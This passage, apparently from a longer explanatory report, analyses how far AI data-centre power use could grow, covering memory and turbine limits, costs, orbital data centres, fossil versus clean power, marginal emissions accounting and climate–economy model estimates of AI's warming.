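| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | Enough for about 25 GW of servers a year through 2027 |
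| Transformers | Two to three years' wait |
| Gas turbines | About five years' wait |
| Grid connections | Five to ten years' wait in many places |

The IEA identified these limits. Memory became the tightest limit on chips only in late 2025. Earlier that year, the tightest limit was advanced packaging, the final stage of production, in which manufacturers enclose the chip in a casing that supplies power and carries away heat. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. Manufacturers are racing to build factories, but each takes about two years to start operating.

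Memory supply would make it hard to keep 2.5 TW running. A fleet of servers cannot exceed yearly production multiplied by server lifetime. At the present memory limit of 25 GW of new servers a year, a five-year lifetime supports a fleet of 125 GW, which would draw about 105 GW on average with cooling. Keeping 2.5 TW running would take about 600 GW of new servers every year, or 24 times that limit.

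Solar manufacturers have expanded that much. The world installed about 30 GW of solar panels in 2011 and about 600 GW in 2024, a twenty-fold rise in 13 years. If memory makers matched that pace from 2027, they would reach 600 GW a year around 2041, and the fleet would reach full size a few years later.

Gas turbines would be even harder to supply if developers generated the power at the data centres. A plant with no grid connection needs spare turbines for breakdowns and sudden jumps in demand, and the IEA estimates that on-site plants need 30 to 70% more capacity than the data centre draws. Supplying 2.5 TW this way would take 3.3 to 4.3 TW of turbines, about twice the capacity of all the world's gas plants. In late 2025, GE Vernova, one of the three companies that make most large turbines, planned to reach a production capacity of 24 GW a year by 2028. Building enough turbines in ten years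 would take at least 14 times that annual output.

High electricity prices would not stop developers, because even expensive power is a modest part of a data centre's total cost. On-site power now costs about $160 to $170 per MWh, according to S&P Global, at least twice what large users typically pay for grid power. At that price, a 1 GW data centre running at 70% of capacity would spend about $1 billion a year on electricity, compared with around $6 billion a year to replace its servers every five years. Companies are ordering turbines at these prices because delays cost them much more than high bills.

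Companies could avoid some grid limits by building data centres elsewhere. New transmission lines take four to eight years, while developers can build a large data centre in one or two. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) models the power grids, gas pipelines and fibre-optic cables of 149 countries. In its model, if companies waited for local grids to expand, 10 to 15% of data centres would still lack a connection in 2030. If they moved the computing to places with spare energy, such as Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula, more than 95% of the delayed capacity could open that year.

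This works because sending data through a cable uses little energy, and many AI jobs can tolerate a short delay. But the model picks the cheapest sites for the world as a whole, while governments increasingly want data centres at home for security and control. The model also covers the delays of 2030, when data centres will draw about 4% of 2.5 TW. Spare energy in Canada and Norway would run out long before demand reached terawatts.

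Local opposition has so far stopped little data-centre capacity. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents in the United States blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion, enough to pay for about 2 GW at current costs. But opposition could grow, because people usually object to data centres near their homes, and 1,300 sites the size of Fairwater would be near many homes.

### What 2.5 TW would cost

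An advanced AI data centre costs $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, including its chips. The IEA says this is five to ten times the cost of a nuclear power station of the same capacity.

At that price, 2.5 TW of data centres would cost $100–125 trillion. The International Monetary Fund put world output in 2025 at about $117 trillion. But if data centres ran at 70% of capacity on average, drawing an average of 2.5 TW would take about 3.6 TW of capacity, which raises the cost to $145–180 trillion.

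The servers would then wear out or become obsolete. If they account for two-thirds of the cost and last five years, replacing them would cost about $22 trillion a year, nearly a fifth of world output. The world now spends about a quarter of its output on all investment, including houses, roads, factories and power stations.

By comparison, the largest technology companies plan to invest about $715 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres, and the IEA's forecast for 2030 implies $3.9 trillion of spending over five years. Even this spending is testing investors' willingness to fund it. According to Epoch AI's recent research, summarised in *AI data centers*, the companies' investment is on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI thinks finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, since companies like Anthropic can still raise what they need.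 That judgement concerns the next few years, when the sums are about a thirtieth of $22 trillion.

The cost per gigawatt could fall. Nvidia keeps roughly 70% of its revenue as gross profit, so more competition could make chips much cheaper. Halving the cost per gigawatt would cut the yearly replacement bill to about $11 trillion, still 9% of today's world economic output. AI would have to earn that money back, and no industry has ever earned that much revenue from an economy of today's size.

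### If AI did the building

All of these limits assume that people do most of the work, at roughly their current speed. Some researchers expect that to change. If AI systems could do the research that improves chips and robots, and the robots could build factories, mines and power stations, output would no longer depend on the number of workers, because machines would build more machines.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson described this process in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). First, AI would make human workers far more productive by directing them. Then robots would take over the physical work, and the stock of robots and factories might double about every year. At that speed, data centre power would grow from 55 GW to 2.5 TW in five and a half years.

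The cost would also be manageable in the economy that these researchers describe. If the world economy grew by 30% a year for ten years, it would be about 14 times as large, and $22 trillion a year, though expensive today, would be less than 2% of its output.

AI is already automating some research. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month.

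Construction has not sped up in the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the largest group of chips training a single model would draw about 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030. The first figure was about right, since the largest site now has 1 GW, but Epoch AI expects the largest site in 2028 to have only 2.3 GW. A company could link several sites to train one model, but Epoch AI's earlier *Power demands of frontier AI training* forecast that the largest training runs would draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030, still well short of 100 GW. Waits for turbines, transformers and grid connections were getting longer while software was speeding up.

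An industrial explosion would not necessarily be a climate disaster. Machines that could build 2.5 TW of data centres in a few years could also build the power stations to run them, with little reason to use gas. The world's factories can already make more than 1 TW of solar panels a year, far more capacity than turbine makers can produce. Because of nights and clouds, a panel delivers about 18% of its rated power on average, so supplying 2.5 TW would take about 14 TW of panels. That is 14 years of output from existing factories, and the panels would also need a vast number of batteries and an area of land about the size of Great Britain.

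However, a company that wants power this year may restart an old coal plant instead of waiting for panels, batteries and permits. If AI advances much faster than new power sources can be built, the dirtiest years could come at the start.

If data centres' power use doubled every year until it reached 2.5 TW, all of it from gas, and clean power then steadily replaced the gas over ten years, data centres would use about 16 terawatt-years of gas power. That is a quarter of the 63 terawatt-years needed for 0.1°C of warming, and it would warm the climate by about 0.026°C. With coal instead of gas, the warming would be about 0.06°C.

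An explosive build-out would therefore have to burn fossil fuels for decades or grow far past 2.5 TW to cause a tenth of a degree of warming. Running 10 TW of AI on gas would take more than four times as much gas as the world burns today. Governments could increase the warming by protecting coal and gas or blocking solar farms and power lines. At tens of terawatts, heat from the machines would also begin to matter, whatever powered them.

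### Data centres in orbit

Some companies want to avoid shortages of land, power and grid connections by putting data centres in space. In an orbit that follows the boundary between day and night, a satellite is in sunlight nearly all the time, so it needs few batteries. Google estimates that a solar panel there could produce up to eight times as much electricity a year as one on the ground.

Getting rid of heat is harder in space than on Earth, because there is no air or water to carry it away. A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, and a flat panel at 60°C radiates about 1,250 watts per square metre, counting both sides. A 1 GW data centre in orbit would need at least 0.8 square kilometres of radiators as well as more than 3 square kilometres of solar panels.

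Companies have demonstrated the idea only on a tiny scale. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a 60 kg satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100 chip, and used the chip to run a small Google model and train an even smaller one. Google tested its own AI chips in a proton beam and found they could withstand more radiation than they would receive in five years in orbit. It planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027.

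SpaceX has much larger plans. In January 2026 it asked the American communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Elon Musk, its chief executive, has said that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts (kW) of computing per tonne, would add 100 GW a year. If the satellites lasted five years, that would keep 500 GW in orbit, a fifth of 2.5 TW.

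Rockets carried a few thousand tonnes into orbit in 2025, so a million tonnes would be a several-hundred-fold increase. Musk's figure of 100 kW per tonne is also far higher than anyone has demonstrated. Starcloud's satellite produced about 12 kW per tonne, counting the chip's full power. Google thinks launch prices could fall below $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. At $200, launch would cost about $2,000 per kW at Musk's ratio and $17,000 at Starcloud's. A data centre on the ground costs $40,000 or more per kW, so the launch cost would be small by comparison only at Musk's ratio.

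If it worked, computing in orbit would cause much less warming than computing powered by gas. SpaceX's Starship burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane to carry about 100 tonnes of payload. At 100 kW per tonne, launching 1 GW would therefore emit about 0.3 MtCO2, as much as a gas plant of that size emits in a month. At Starcloud's power per tonne, the launches would emit as much as the plant does in about eight months.

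## Will the new data centres run on fossil fuels or clean power?

New data centres will run on both fossil fuels and clean power, in roughly equal shares over the next ten years. The IEA's *Energy supply for AI* projects that coal and gas will provide over 40% of the extra electricity data centres use between 2024 and 2030. BloombergNEF puts the fossil share of the extra generation at 51%, according to Energy-Storage.news' *BloombergNEF ups BESS forecast as renewables add resilience*.

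The choice of fuel can change a data centre's effect on the climate about twenty-fold. If data centres used as much electricity each year as the IEA expects them to use in 2030, 25 years on coal would warm the planet by about 0.01°C, compared with 0.0005°C on near-clean power.

### The case for clean power

Solar output is growing by much more each year than data centres' electricity use. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts about 600 TWh of extra solar output in 2026, roughly the same as in 2025. Data centres added 70 to 130 TWh of demand in 2025, depending on the estimate, so the extra solar output alone could have covered that growth about five to nine times over. BloombergNEF (2026) expects solar to become the world's largest source of electricity by 2032.

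Clean technology is also holding down total emissions. Corinne Le Quéré, a climate scientist at the University of East Anglia, and her colleagues found in *Nature Climate Change* that the growth of solar, wind and electric vehicles now offsets about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause (Carbon Brief, *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026*, 2026). If energy demand keeps growing at the same pace, these technologies would have to expand about one and a half times as fast to offset all of those emissions. Le Quéré thinks a further acceleration could "turn the tide on global emissions within a few years".

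Similarly, Evans reports that in the IEA's latest outlook, global CO2 emissions may have peaked in 2025 and renewables should become the world's largest energy source in the early 2040s. The oil shock that followed the Iran conflict hardly changed the IEA's main scenarios, and many governments now see electrification as a way to depend less on imported fuel. A peak in 2025 is not certain, though. The Global Carbon Project's range for 2026 emissions runs from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise, and the study in *Nature Climate Change* concluded that clean technology is not yet growing fast enough for a lasting decline.

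Technology companies are helping to pay for this growth. They signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. In these contracts, called power purchase agreements, a company promises to buy a plant's output for many years. Technology companies are also buying power from existing nuclear stations and have made conditional deals for small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories. The deals for small modular reactors grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW in April 2026.

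If all 45 GW of reactors were built and ran 90% of the time, they would generate about 355 TWh a year, more than a third of what the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030. But the companies have to buy only if the projects meet their conditions, and the IEA does not expect small reactors to supply much power until after 2030. BloombergNEF notes that nobody has yet proven new nuclear, geothermal or storage technologies at sufficient scale.

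The IEA expects data centres' power to get cleaner in most places. By 2030, it expects renewables and nuclear to supply 85% of that power in Europe and nearly 60% in Japan and South Korea, up from 35% in those two countries today. By 2035, it expects them to supply over half in the United States and nearly 60% in China.

### Why coal and gas keep supplying new demand

The IEA estimates that coal supplies about 30% of the electricity that data centres use worldwide, renewables 27%, gas 26% and nuclear 15%. These figures are based on the mix of power stations near each data centre and ignore contracts to buy clean power elsewhere.

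Most data centres are in countries that burn a lot of fossil fuel. In the United States, gas supplies over 40% of their electricity, and the IEA expects gas to supply another 130 TWh a year by 2030 and renewables another 110 TWh. In China, most data centres are in the east, where coal supplies nearly 70% of their power. Coal and renewables there would each supply about 90 TWh more.

Faster data-centre growth would make the power mix dirtier. In the IEA's Lift-Off Case, renewable generation for data centres grows about 45% more by 2030 than in the Base Case, but long queues for grid connections limit further growth, and fossil fuels supply most of the rest. Gas generation grows one and a half times as fast as in the Base Case and coal generation twice as fast. Estimates of warming from a terawatt-scale build-out should therefore allow for dirtier power than today's data centres use.

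The IEA has also become less optimistic about the power mix. In 2025 it expected data-centre emissions to peak at around 320 MtCO2 in 2030 and fall to about 300 Mt in 2035. It now expects 350 Mt in 2035, even though its Base Case forecast for electricity use that year is unchanged at 1,193 TWh. Its forecast for emissions per unit of electricity in 2035 is therefore about a sixth higher than it was a year earlier.

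American policy is probably one reason. The Trump administration is phasing out tax credits for renewables, and the IEA has lowered its forecast for new US wind and solar power, according to Carbon Brief's *AI boom means US is now 'investing more' in fossil-fuel power*. Many US technology companies are also trying to avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own gas plants.

*BloombergNEF's New Energy Outlook 2025 (2025)* modelled the power stations needed to meet data centres' extra demand by 2035. In this model, solar, wind and batteries made up 56% of the 362 GW of capacity, but fossil fuels provided 64% of the electricity because gas and coal plants can run day and night. Most of the extra coal capacity and a third of the extra gas capacity came from keeping old plants open longer.

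This extra fossil power would add 3.5 GtCO2 over a decade, according to the Bangkok Post's *Energy-hungry AI to prop up fossil fuels*. Those emissions would warm the planet by about 0.0016°C. If demand grew steadily, they would amount to nearly 0.6 tonnes of CO2 for each extra megawatt-hour (MWh), well above the present data-centre average of 0.43. For emissions to be that high, most of the fossil power would have to come from coal.

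BloombergNEF cut its forecast of the fossil share of data centres' additional electricity from 64% to 51% in its 2026 outlook. It also expects data centres to raise the power sector's emissions by 6% by 2035, which would be about 840 Mt a year if measured against today's emissions. That looks too high, because BloombergNEF expects data centres' electricity use to triple, adding about 1,000 TWh, and even if coal supplied the whole fossil share, this would add less than 500 Mt a year. The 6% makes sense only if BloombergNEF means a share of a much smaller total in 2035.

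### What a new gas plant commits

Worldwide orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. Orders for gas plants reached 130 GW, the most in 25 years. American demand was a major factor, though electricity use is also rising for reasons unrelated to AI.

A gas plant can run for 40 years, so one ordered during an AI boom may still be producing emissions in the 2060s. Once the plant is built, its main running cost is fuel. A solar farm that would have been cheaper than building and running the plant may not be cheaper than the fuel alone. Economists call this lock-in, and it can keep the plant open even after the data centre it served has closed.

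The total depends on how hard the plant runs and for how long. These figures are for 1 GW of gas capacity:

| How the plant runs | MtCO2 a year | MtCO2 over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient plant at full power for 40 years | 3.5 | 140 |
| Efficient plant at 60% of capacity for 40 years | 2.1 | 84 |
| Simple on-site turbines at 47% of capacity for 40 years | 2.0 | 82 |
| The same turbines for five years, until the grid takes over | 2.0 | 10 |

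The 47% is based on the assumptions that the on-site plant has 50% more capacity than the data centre's peak demand, to allow for spare machines, and that the data centre uses 70% of that peak on average.

Global Energy Monitor, a research group that tracks power plants, estimated in January 2026 that 252 GW of planned American gas and oil plants would emit 12.1 GtCO2 over their lifetimes, according to Particle News. That is 48 Mt per gigawatt, about what efficient plants would emit running at a third of capacity for 40 years. Plants that serve data centres would probably run closer to full capacity, so 84 Mt per gigawatt seems a reasonable central figure. That much CO2 would warm the planet by about 0.00004°C.

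The planned capacity has since grown quickly. In August, *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026) counted 378 GW of American gas capacity in development, of which 189 GW would power data centres directly. If companies built all 189 GW and each gigawatt emitted 84 Mt, the plants would emit 16 Gt in total, enough to warm the planet by 0.007°C.

Most of the proposed gas plants for data centres will probably never open. Jenny Martos, who compiled the count for Global Energy Monitor, thinks almost nobody can now tell the speculative proposals from the realistic ones, according to Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026). Michael Thomas of the research firm Cleanview, quoted by Human Progress, estimates that only about 30% of proposed American gas projects have historically reached operation. At that rate, the data-centre plants would emit about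 4.8 Gt and cause 0.002°C of warming. Companies have started building only 16.9 GW of them (Jaffe, 2026).

The IEA's forecast of 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas by 2030 is consistent with that number. When the IEA tracked American on-site projects by satellite, only about a fifth had begun clearing land or building. Many developers are turning to gas engines, which are faster to install, because large turbines are hard to get. On-site gas capacity could double or triple from its 2030 level during the 2030s if the queues for grid connections stay long.

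Keeping an old coal plant open can be as harmful as building a gas plant. A 1 GW coal plant that runs at half capacity for ten extra years emits about 42 Mt of CO2, as much as the efficient gas plant running at 60% does in 20 years. The London School of Economics reports that owners are already delaying coal closures to meet AI demand. A count of new power stations will miss these delays.

### Counting emissions site by site

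Most global estimates start from the number of servers sold, which doesn't show where companies installed them. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, by Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), instead starts from an inventory of 9,946 data centres, which they assembled from operators' websites, government and grid records, permits and other public evidence.

Xie and colleagues then had to work out which data centres were mainly for AI. Only 181 records had clear public evidence of this, such as an announcement of AI chips at a particular site. They trained a machine-learning model on these records to recognise the typical features of an AI site, such as very high power use per rack and liquid cooling. Because companies often don't disclose what their servers do, they treated data centres with no public evidence of AI as unknown. They counted each borderline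 site as a fraction of an AI site.

For each site, they multiplied its power capacity by the hours in a year and by the share of capacity they expected it to use, with allowances for cooling, for new sites filling up gradually and for planned projects that may never open. They then calculated the carbon intensity of its power:

site's intensity = (1 − b) × grid intensity + b × on-site intensity

Here b is the share of its electricity that the site generates itself. If a data centre took half its power from a grid at 0.2 tonnes per MWh and half from its own turbines at 0.5, its intensity would be 0.35 tonnes per MWh.

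| Grid path | MtCO2e from AI data centres | Places where emissions fall, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, actual | 20.4 | – |
| 2030, current policies | 68.7 | 6 |
| 2030, countries meet their climate pledges | 53.6 | 17 |
| 2030, on the way to net zero in 2050 | 48.3 | 32 |

The 80 places are countries and American states. MtCO2e means millions of tonnes of CO2, with other greenhouse gases converted to their CO2 equivalent. Electricity use rises from 57 to about 250 TWh on every path, so the paths differ only in how clean the grid is. Even on the net-zero path, emissions more than double in six years because companies build data centres faster than grids get cleaner.

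Emissions depend heavily on where the data centres are. In 2030, British AI data centres would use 8.1 TWh and emit 0.7 Mt, while Chinese ones would use nearly twice as much electricity and emit ten times as much. The United States would have 73% of the AI capacity, but half of the emissions that renewables and electric vehicles avoid worldwide are in China, according to the Global Carbon Project. The world's fastest clean-power growth is therefore mostly happening away from the largest AI build-out.

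In the United States, on-site gas cancels much of the benefit of a cleaner grid. Texas's AI data centres would emit about 17 Mt in 2030 if its grid stayed as it was in 2024. Wind and solar would cut that to 10 Mt if every site used the grid, but on-site generation, most of it gas, brings the total back up to 16 Mt. In Tennessee, on-site gas raises emissions from data centres' power from 0.33 to 0.51 tonnes per MWh.

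Xie and colleagues expect on-site generation to supply 20% of the electricity for American AI data centres in 2030. On the net-zero path, generating this power on site emits about 17 Mt more than drawing it from the grid would. That extra amount is 35% of AI data centres' emissions worldwide, and more than AI data centres in all other countries emit together.

Xie and colleagues' totals are probably too low. The IEA's figures imply that AI-focused data centres used about 100 TWh in 2024 and will use 465 TWh in 2030, nearly twice their estimates for both years. If the IEA's 2030 figure is right and the power is as clean as in their estimate, emissions that year would be nearly 130 Mt. Their totals also leave out leaked methane and the emissions from making chips and constructing buildings. Their range for 2030, 61 to 74 Mt, reflects uncertainty about how much power the sites use, but not about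 which sites run AI or how quickly grids get cleaner.

The 17 Mt penalty may be too high, because it assumes that a data centre on the grid would cause only the grid's average CO2 emissions per MWh. If the grid would have met the extra demand by running efficient gas plants harder, on-site turbines would emit only 0.1 to 0.2 tonnes more per MWh, and the penalty on some 35 TWh would be 4 to 7 Mt. So on-site gas emits much more than the grid only if the grid can meet new demand with clean power.

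### Average or marginal emissions?

Average intensities are useful for dividing a grid's known emissions among its customers. Suppose ten equal customers share the same half-nuclear, half-gas grid, with an average intensity of 0.2 tonnes per MWh and a marginal intensity of 0.4. If each customer calculates its emissions from the average, their reports add up to the grid's real emissions, but if each uses the marginal figure, they add up to twice that.

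An inventory like Xie and colleagues' therefore needs averages, while an estimate of the warming that AI causes needs marginal figures.

The extra emissions a new data centre causes change over time. In the short run, existing power stations have to supply it, and the ones that raise their output usually burn gas or coal. Fuel prices can determine which. American coal use rose in 2025 because gas was expensive, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*. If the extra power comes from coal, the data centre causes more than twice as much CO2 as it would with efficient gas plants.

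Over several years, higher demand also affects which plants companies build and which they close. If most new plants are wind and solar farms, the long-run figure can be far below the short-run one. If the demand mainly keeps old coal plants open, as in BloombergNEF's 2025 model, it can be higher. For a 1 GW data centre running all year on the grid in the example, the choice of method gives very different answers:

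| How to count | Tonnes of CO2 per MWh | MtCO2 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with an existing nuclear plant | 0 | 0 |
| Long run, if three-quarters of the new power is clean | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Grid average | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Short run, from efficient gas plants | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| On-site simple turbines | 0.5 | 4.4 |

The long-run figure is the best guide to warming, since CO2 accumulates over a data centre's whole life. Suppose a site runs for 20 years, with an intensity of 0.5 for the first three, when gas and coal supply its power, and 0.2 after that, once new plants are running. Its lifetime average would be about 0.25, and nearly 70% of its emissions would come after the third year. But the long-run figure is also the hardest to know, because it depends on what companies and governments would have built without AI.

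### What a clean-power contract changes

In MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026), John Sterman, who studies complex systems at the school, describes a large technology firm that announced its new AI data centre would run entirely on carbon-free power from an existing nuclear plant. The plant's output did not increase, so the homes and businesses it had been supplying needed the same amount of electricity from elsewhere on the grid, where coal and gas supply nearly 60% of the power.

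If the contract is for 1 GW and efficient gas plants fill the gap, they emit an extra 3.5 MtCO2 a year. If coal and gas plants each fill half the gap, they emit an extra 5.9 Mt. The company reports none of these emissions.

He is right about this case, since the data centre causes the same emissions as it would if it had connected to the grid without a contract. But if the nuclear plant had been about to close, the contract would have kept 1 GW of clean power running, and the data centre would not have used power that homes and businesses would otherwise have had.

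Microsoft's deal at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is a stronger example. The owner shut the plant's working reactor in 2019 because it was losing money. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the reactor's output for 20 years, which gave the owner a reason to restart it. The reactor can produce 835 MW, and nobody else would have had that power without the contract.

New wind and solar farms raise the same question. Banks lend more cheaply to a developer who already has a buyer, so a contract can get a farm built that would otherwise have stayed on paper. But if the developer could easily have found another buyer, the technology company has only bought power that was coming anyway. A simple formula covers the cases in between:

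added emissions = electricity used × marginal intensity × (1 − share of the power that is new because of the contract)

Suppose a 1 GW data centre would cause 3.5 Mt of CO2 a year, and its owner buys as much wind power as it uses. If half of that wind power exists only because of the contract, the data centre still adds about 1.8 Mt a year.

Technology companies' investments could also affect energy use well beyond their own sites. S&P Global expects their money to support new power plants of every kind, including gas, but thinks the need to offset emissions could also draw investment into expensive carbon-free technologies such as nuclear power and thermal batteries. If early orders made these technologies cheaper, other industries and countries could use them too. Researchers at LSE think AI is more likely to speed up electrification and renewables in the long run than to derail them. Both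 views are plausible, but the evidence so far is mostly contracts and announcements, while the gas plants already under construction will add emissions if they run.

Whether a data centre runs on clean power also depends on when that power is generated. Most companies match their electricity use with clean power over a whole year. Suppose a 1 GW data centre runs constantly and buys as much solar power as it uses in a year, all generated during eight hours a day. It uses a third of that power directly, sends the rest to the grid during the day and draws the same amount back at night. The solar power matches 100% of its use over the year, but only a third of its use hour by hour.

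If the midday surplus lets gas plants burn less fuel, it avoids about 2.3 Mt of emissions a year, which cancels the emissions from the gas plants that supply the data centre at night. But as more solar farms connect to the grid, the midday surplus increasingly replaces other solar power instead of gas, while the night-time emissions remain. Annual matching therefore works best on grids with little solar power, and less well as they add more.

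Hourly matching avoids this problem because the company must buy clean power for each hour in which it uses electricity. This requires batteries, nuclear power or a mix of wind and solar, and costs more than annual matching. Qingyu Xu, Jesse Jenkins and colleagues at Princeton University modelled both approaches for American grids. In their model, hourly matching could cut long-run emissions substantially. Annual matching hardly changed them, because the contracts mostly paid for wind and solar farms that developers would have built anyway.

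Some data centres could cut their emissions by changing when they run. The IEA thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, mainly to smooth sudden swings in the power that AI chips draw. With the right incentives, those batteries could also store midday solar power for a few hours, but companies would need to install many more to power a site through the night.

### Emission caps and competition for clean power

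In the European Union, power stations need a permit for every tonne of CO2 they emit, and governments reduce the number of permits each year. If a new data centre makes a gas plant burn more, the plant has to buy permits that another plant or factory would otherwise have used. This raises the price of permits, and someone else cuts emissions. As long as the limit on permits holds, the data centre adds almost nothing to total emissions, whatever fuel the local plant burns.

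Even under an emissions cap, the extra demand makes other companies and households pay more. The cap may also weaken, because the EU cancels some unused permits and extra demand leaves fewer to cancel. Governments may add permits if the permit price gets too high, and a technology boom that raises electricity bills would give them a reason to.

Few of the new AI data centres would be under such a cap. The United States has no national cap on CO2, and Texas, where Xie and colleagues expect a quarter of the world's AI capacity to be in 2030, has no state cap. Oregon's law has a similar effect to a cap because it requires electricity suppliers to cut their emissions by 80% by 2030. Xie and colleagues expect AI data centres there to use nearly twice as much electricity by then and emit about half as much CO2. But a law that applies only to suppliers may not stop a data centre from generating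 its own electricity from gas.

Without a cap, data centres compete with other uses for clean power. A TWh of wind power used by a data centre can't also replace coal or charge cars. The table shows roughly how much CO2 the same TWh could avoid if used elsewhere.

| Use of 1 TWh of clean power | MtCO2 avoided |
|---|---|
| Replacing coal power | 0.95 |
| Running electric cars instead of petrol cars | 0.85 |
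| Heating homes with heat pumps instead of gas boilers | 0.65 |
| Replacing efficient gas power | 0.4 |

The cars drive about 5 billion km on that electricity, and the heat pumps deliver three times as much heat as the electricity they use. By this measure, even a data centre that runs entirely on wind power adds to emissions if the wind farm would have been built anyway.

Clean power has only just begun to grow faster than electricity demand. In the University of Sussex's *Energy-hungry AI and air conditioning risk wiping out climate gains*, researchers at Sussex and the Central European University warn that AI and air conditioning could help to reverse this.

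Data centres compete with other users for clean power only if it is scarce. Solar panels are plentiful. The world installed about 655 GW in 2025, well below what its factories can make. Grid connections are much harder to get, so a data centre where the grid is crowded can delay a solar farm or a bus depot for years. A data centre takes nothing from other projects if its developer pays for a new line that others can use, or builds its own solar farm and batteries in a place with no queue.

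## What do climate–economy models say about AI's total effect on warming?

Two research teams added AI to climate–economy models in 2026. Both found that the economic growth AI brings could cause at least as much warming as its data centres. They estimate that AI would add between 0.1°C and 0.8°C of warming by 2100. The top of that range is more than half the warming people have caused so far.

Both teams assume weak climate policy and more than 3°C of warming by 2100 even without AI speeding up growth. If the world instead cuts its emissions steadily to zero this century, a similar boost to growth would add about 0.05°C.

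### How output turns into warming

Many climate–economy models build on an identity named after the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya:

CO2 emissions = population × output per person × energy per unit of output × CO2 per unit of energy

For small changes, the percentages add up. Suppose population grows by 0.8% a year and output per person by 1.5%, while the economy uses 1.5% less energy per dollar and each unit of energy emits 1% less CO2. Emissions then fall by 0.2% a year. If AI adds 0.5 percentage points to economic growth and nothing else changes, emissions rise by 0.3% a year. So when emissions are near a peak, as they may be now, a modest increase in economic growth can keep them rising.

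The models then calculate the warming from those emissions, and some also calculate the economic damage it causes. That damage reduces output, but this does little to limit warming. Tebaldi (2026) found that including such feedbacks changed warming in 2100 by less than 0.1°C.

AI affects emissions directly when data centres use electricity, and indirectly when it raises output per person. Each route has its own rebound effect. In the direct case, cheaper computing leads people to use more of it. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) compares this with Jevons' paradox. The Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's total use of coal.

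The indirect rebound comes from people spending extra income. John Sterman gives the example of a family that saves thousands of dollars a year by driving an electric car and spends the money on a trip to Disney World. The trip can cause more emissions than the car avoids.

The size of the indirect rebound depends on an elasticity, the percentage by which energy demand rises when output rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 1, energy demand grows as fast as the economy, and with 0.5 it grows half as fast.

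### Data centres alone

En-ROADS is an online simulator that the non-profit Climate Interactive developed with MIT Sloan. Users choose climate policies and assumptions, and the model calculates energy use, emissions and temperature up to 2100. In July 2026 its developers added data centres as a separate sector, as Climate Interactive's *New in En‑ROADS* (2026) describes. The sector covers every kind of data centre, and the model calculates its electricity use with a version of Kaya's identity:

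electricity = population × output per person × computing per unit of output × energy per unit of computing

Climate Interactive's *Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence in En-ROADS* presents a baseline without new climate policies. In it, data centres' electricity use grows by 2.9% a year, from 810 TWh in 2026 (over 40% more than the IEA's figures imply) to nearly 6,500 TWh in 2100. Their annual emissions rise more slowly, from 0.4 to 1.25 GtCO2, because the grid's carbon intensity falls by about 60%.

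According to MIT Sloan's summary of work by Sterman and Jennifer Turliuk, AI would directly cause roughly 0.1°C of warming by 2100. If every 1,000 Gt of CO2 causes 0.45°C of warming, that would take about 220 Gt. But if emissions rise roughly linearly from 0.4 to 1.25 Gt a year, they would total about 60 Gt by 2100 and cause 0.03°C of warming.

Emitting 220 Gt by 2100 would take an average of 3 Gt a year. If emissions rose in a straight line from today's 0.4 Gt, they would have to reach 5.6 Gt in 2100, about four and a half times the baseline figure. With the baseline's power mix, data centres would use 29,000 TWh that year, nearly as much electricity as the whole world generates now. Their electricity use would have to grow by 5% a year for 74 years to reach that level.

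The gap may be mostly rounding, since the published temperatures are in tenths of a degree. *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?*, Walsh's article for MIT Sloan, describes the effect only as "on the order of a tenth of a degree". The published emissions fit a warming of 0.03°C much better than 0.1°C.

The 3.3°C of warming in the En-ROADS baseline already includes emissions from data centres. Climate Interactive's *Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence (AI) FAQs* explains that the developers moved data centres out of the broader industry sector, which left the baseline temperature unchanged. But an earlier Climate Interactive note said the model did not include future energy demand from AI, because the forecasts its developers checked it against mostly predated the mass adoption of ChatGPT. Some of the growth now assigned to data centres may therefore have been taken from the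 forecast for other industries, in which case AI would add more warming than the model projects.

Cutting AI's energy intensity to a quarter would reduce warming by a negligible amount, according to MIT Sloan. If AI's direct effect is 0.03°C, such a cut could save at most about 0.02°C, and the extra AI use it encourages would offset part of that. The model's learning curves also make computing more efficient as capacity grows, but total electricity use can still rise. For example, if energy per unit of computing falls by 20% each time capacity doubles, three doublings would cut energy per unit by about half but multiply capacity by eight, so total electricity use would be about four times as high.

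### A quarter more output

The En-ROADS baseline includes no economic boost from AI because economists disagree so much about its size. When Sterman and Turliuk assumed that AI eventually raises world output by 25%, expected warming in 2100 rose from 3.3 to 3.6°C.

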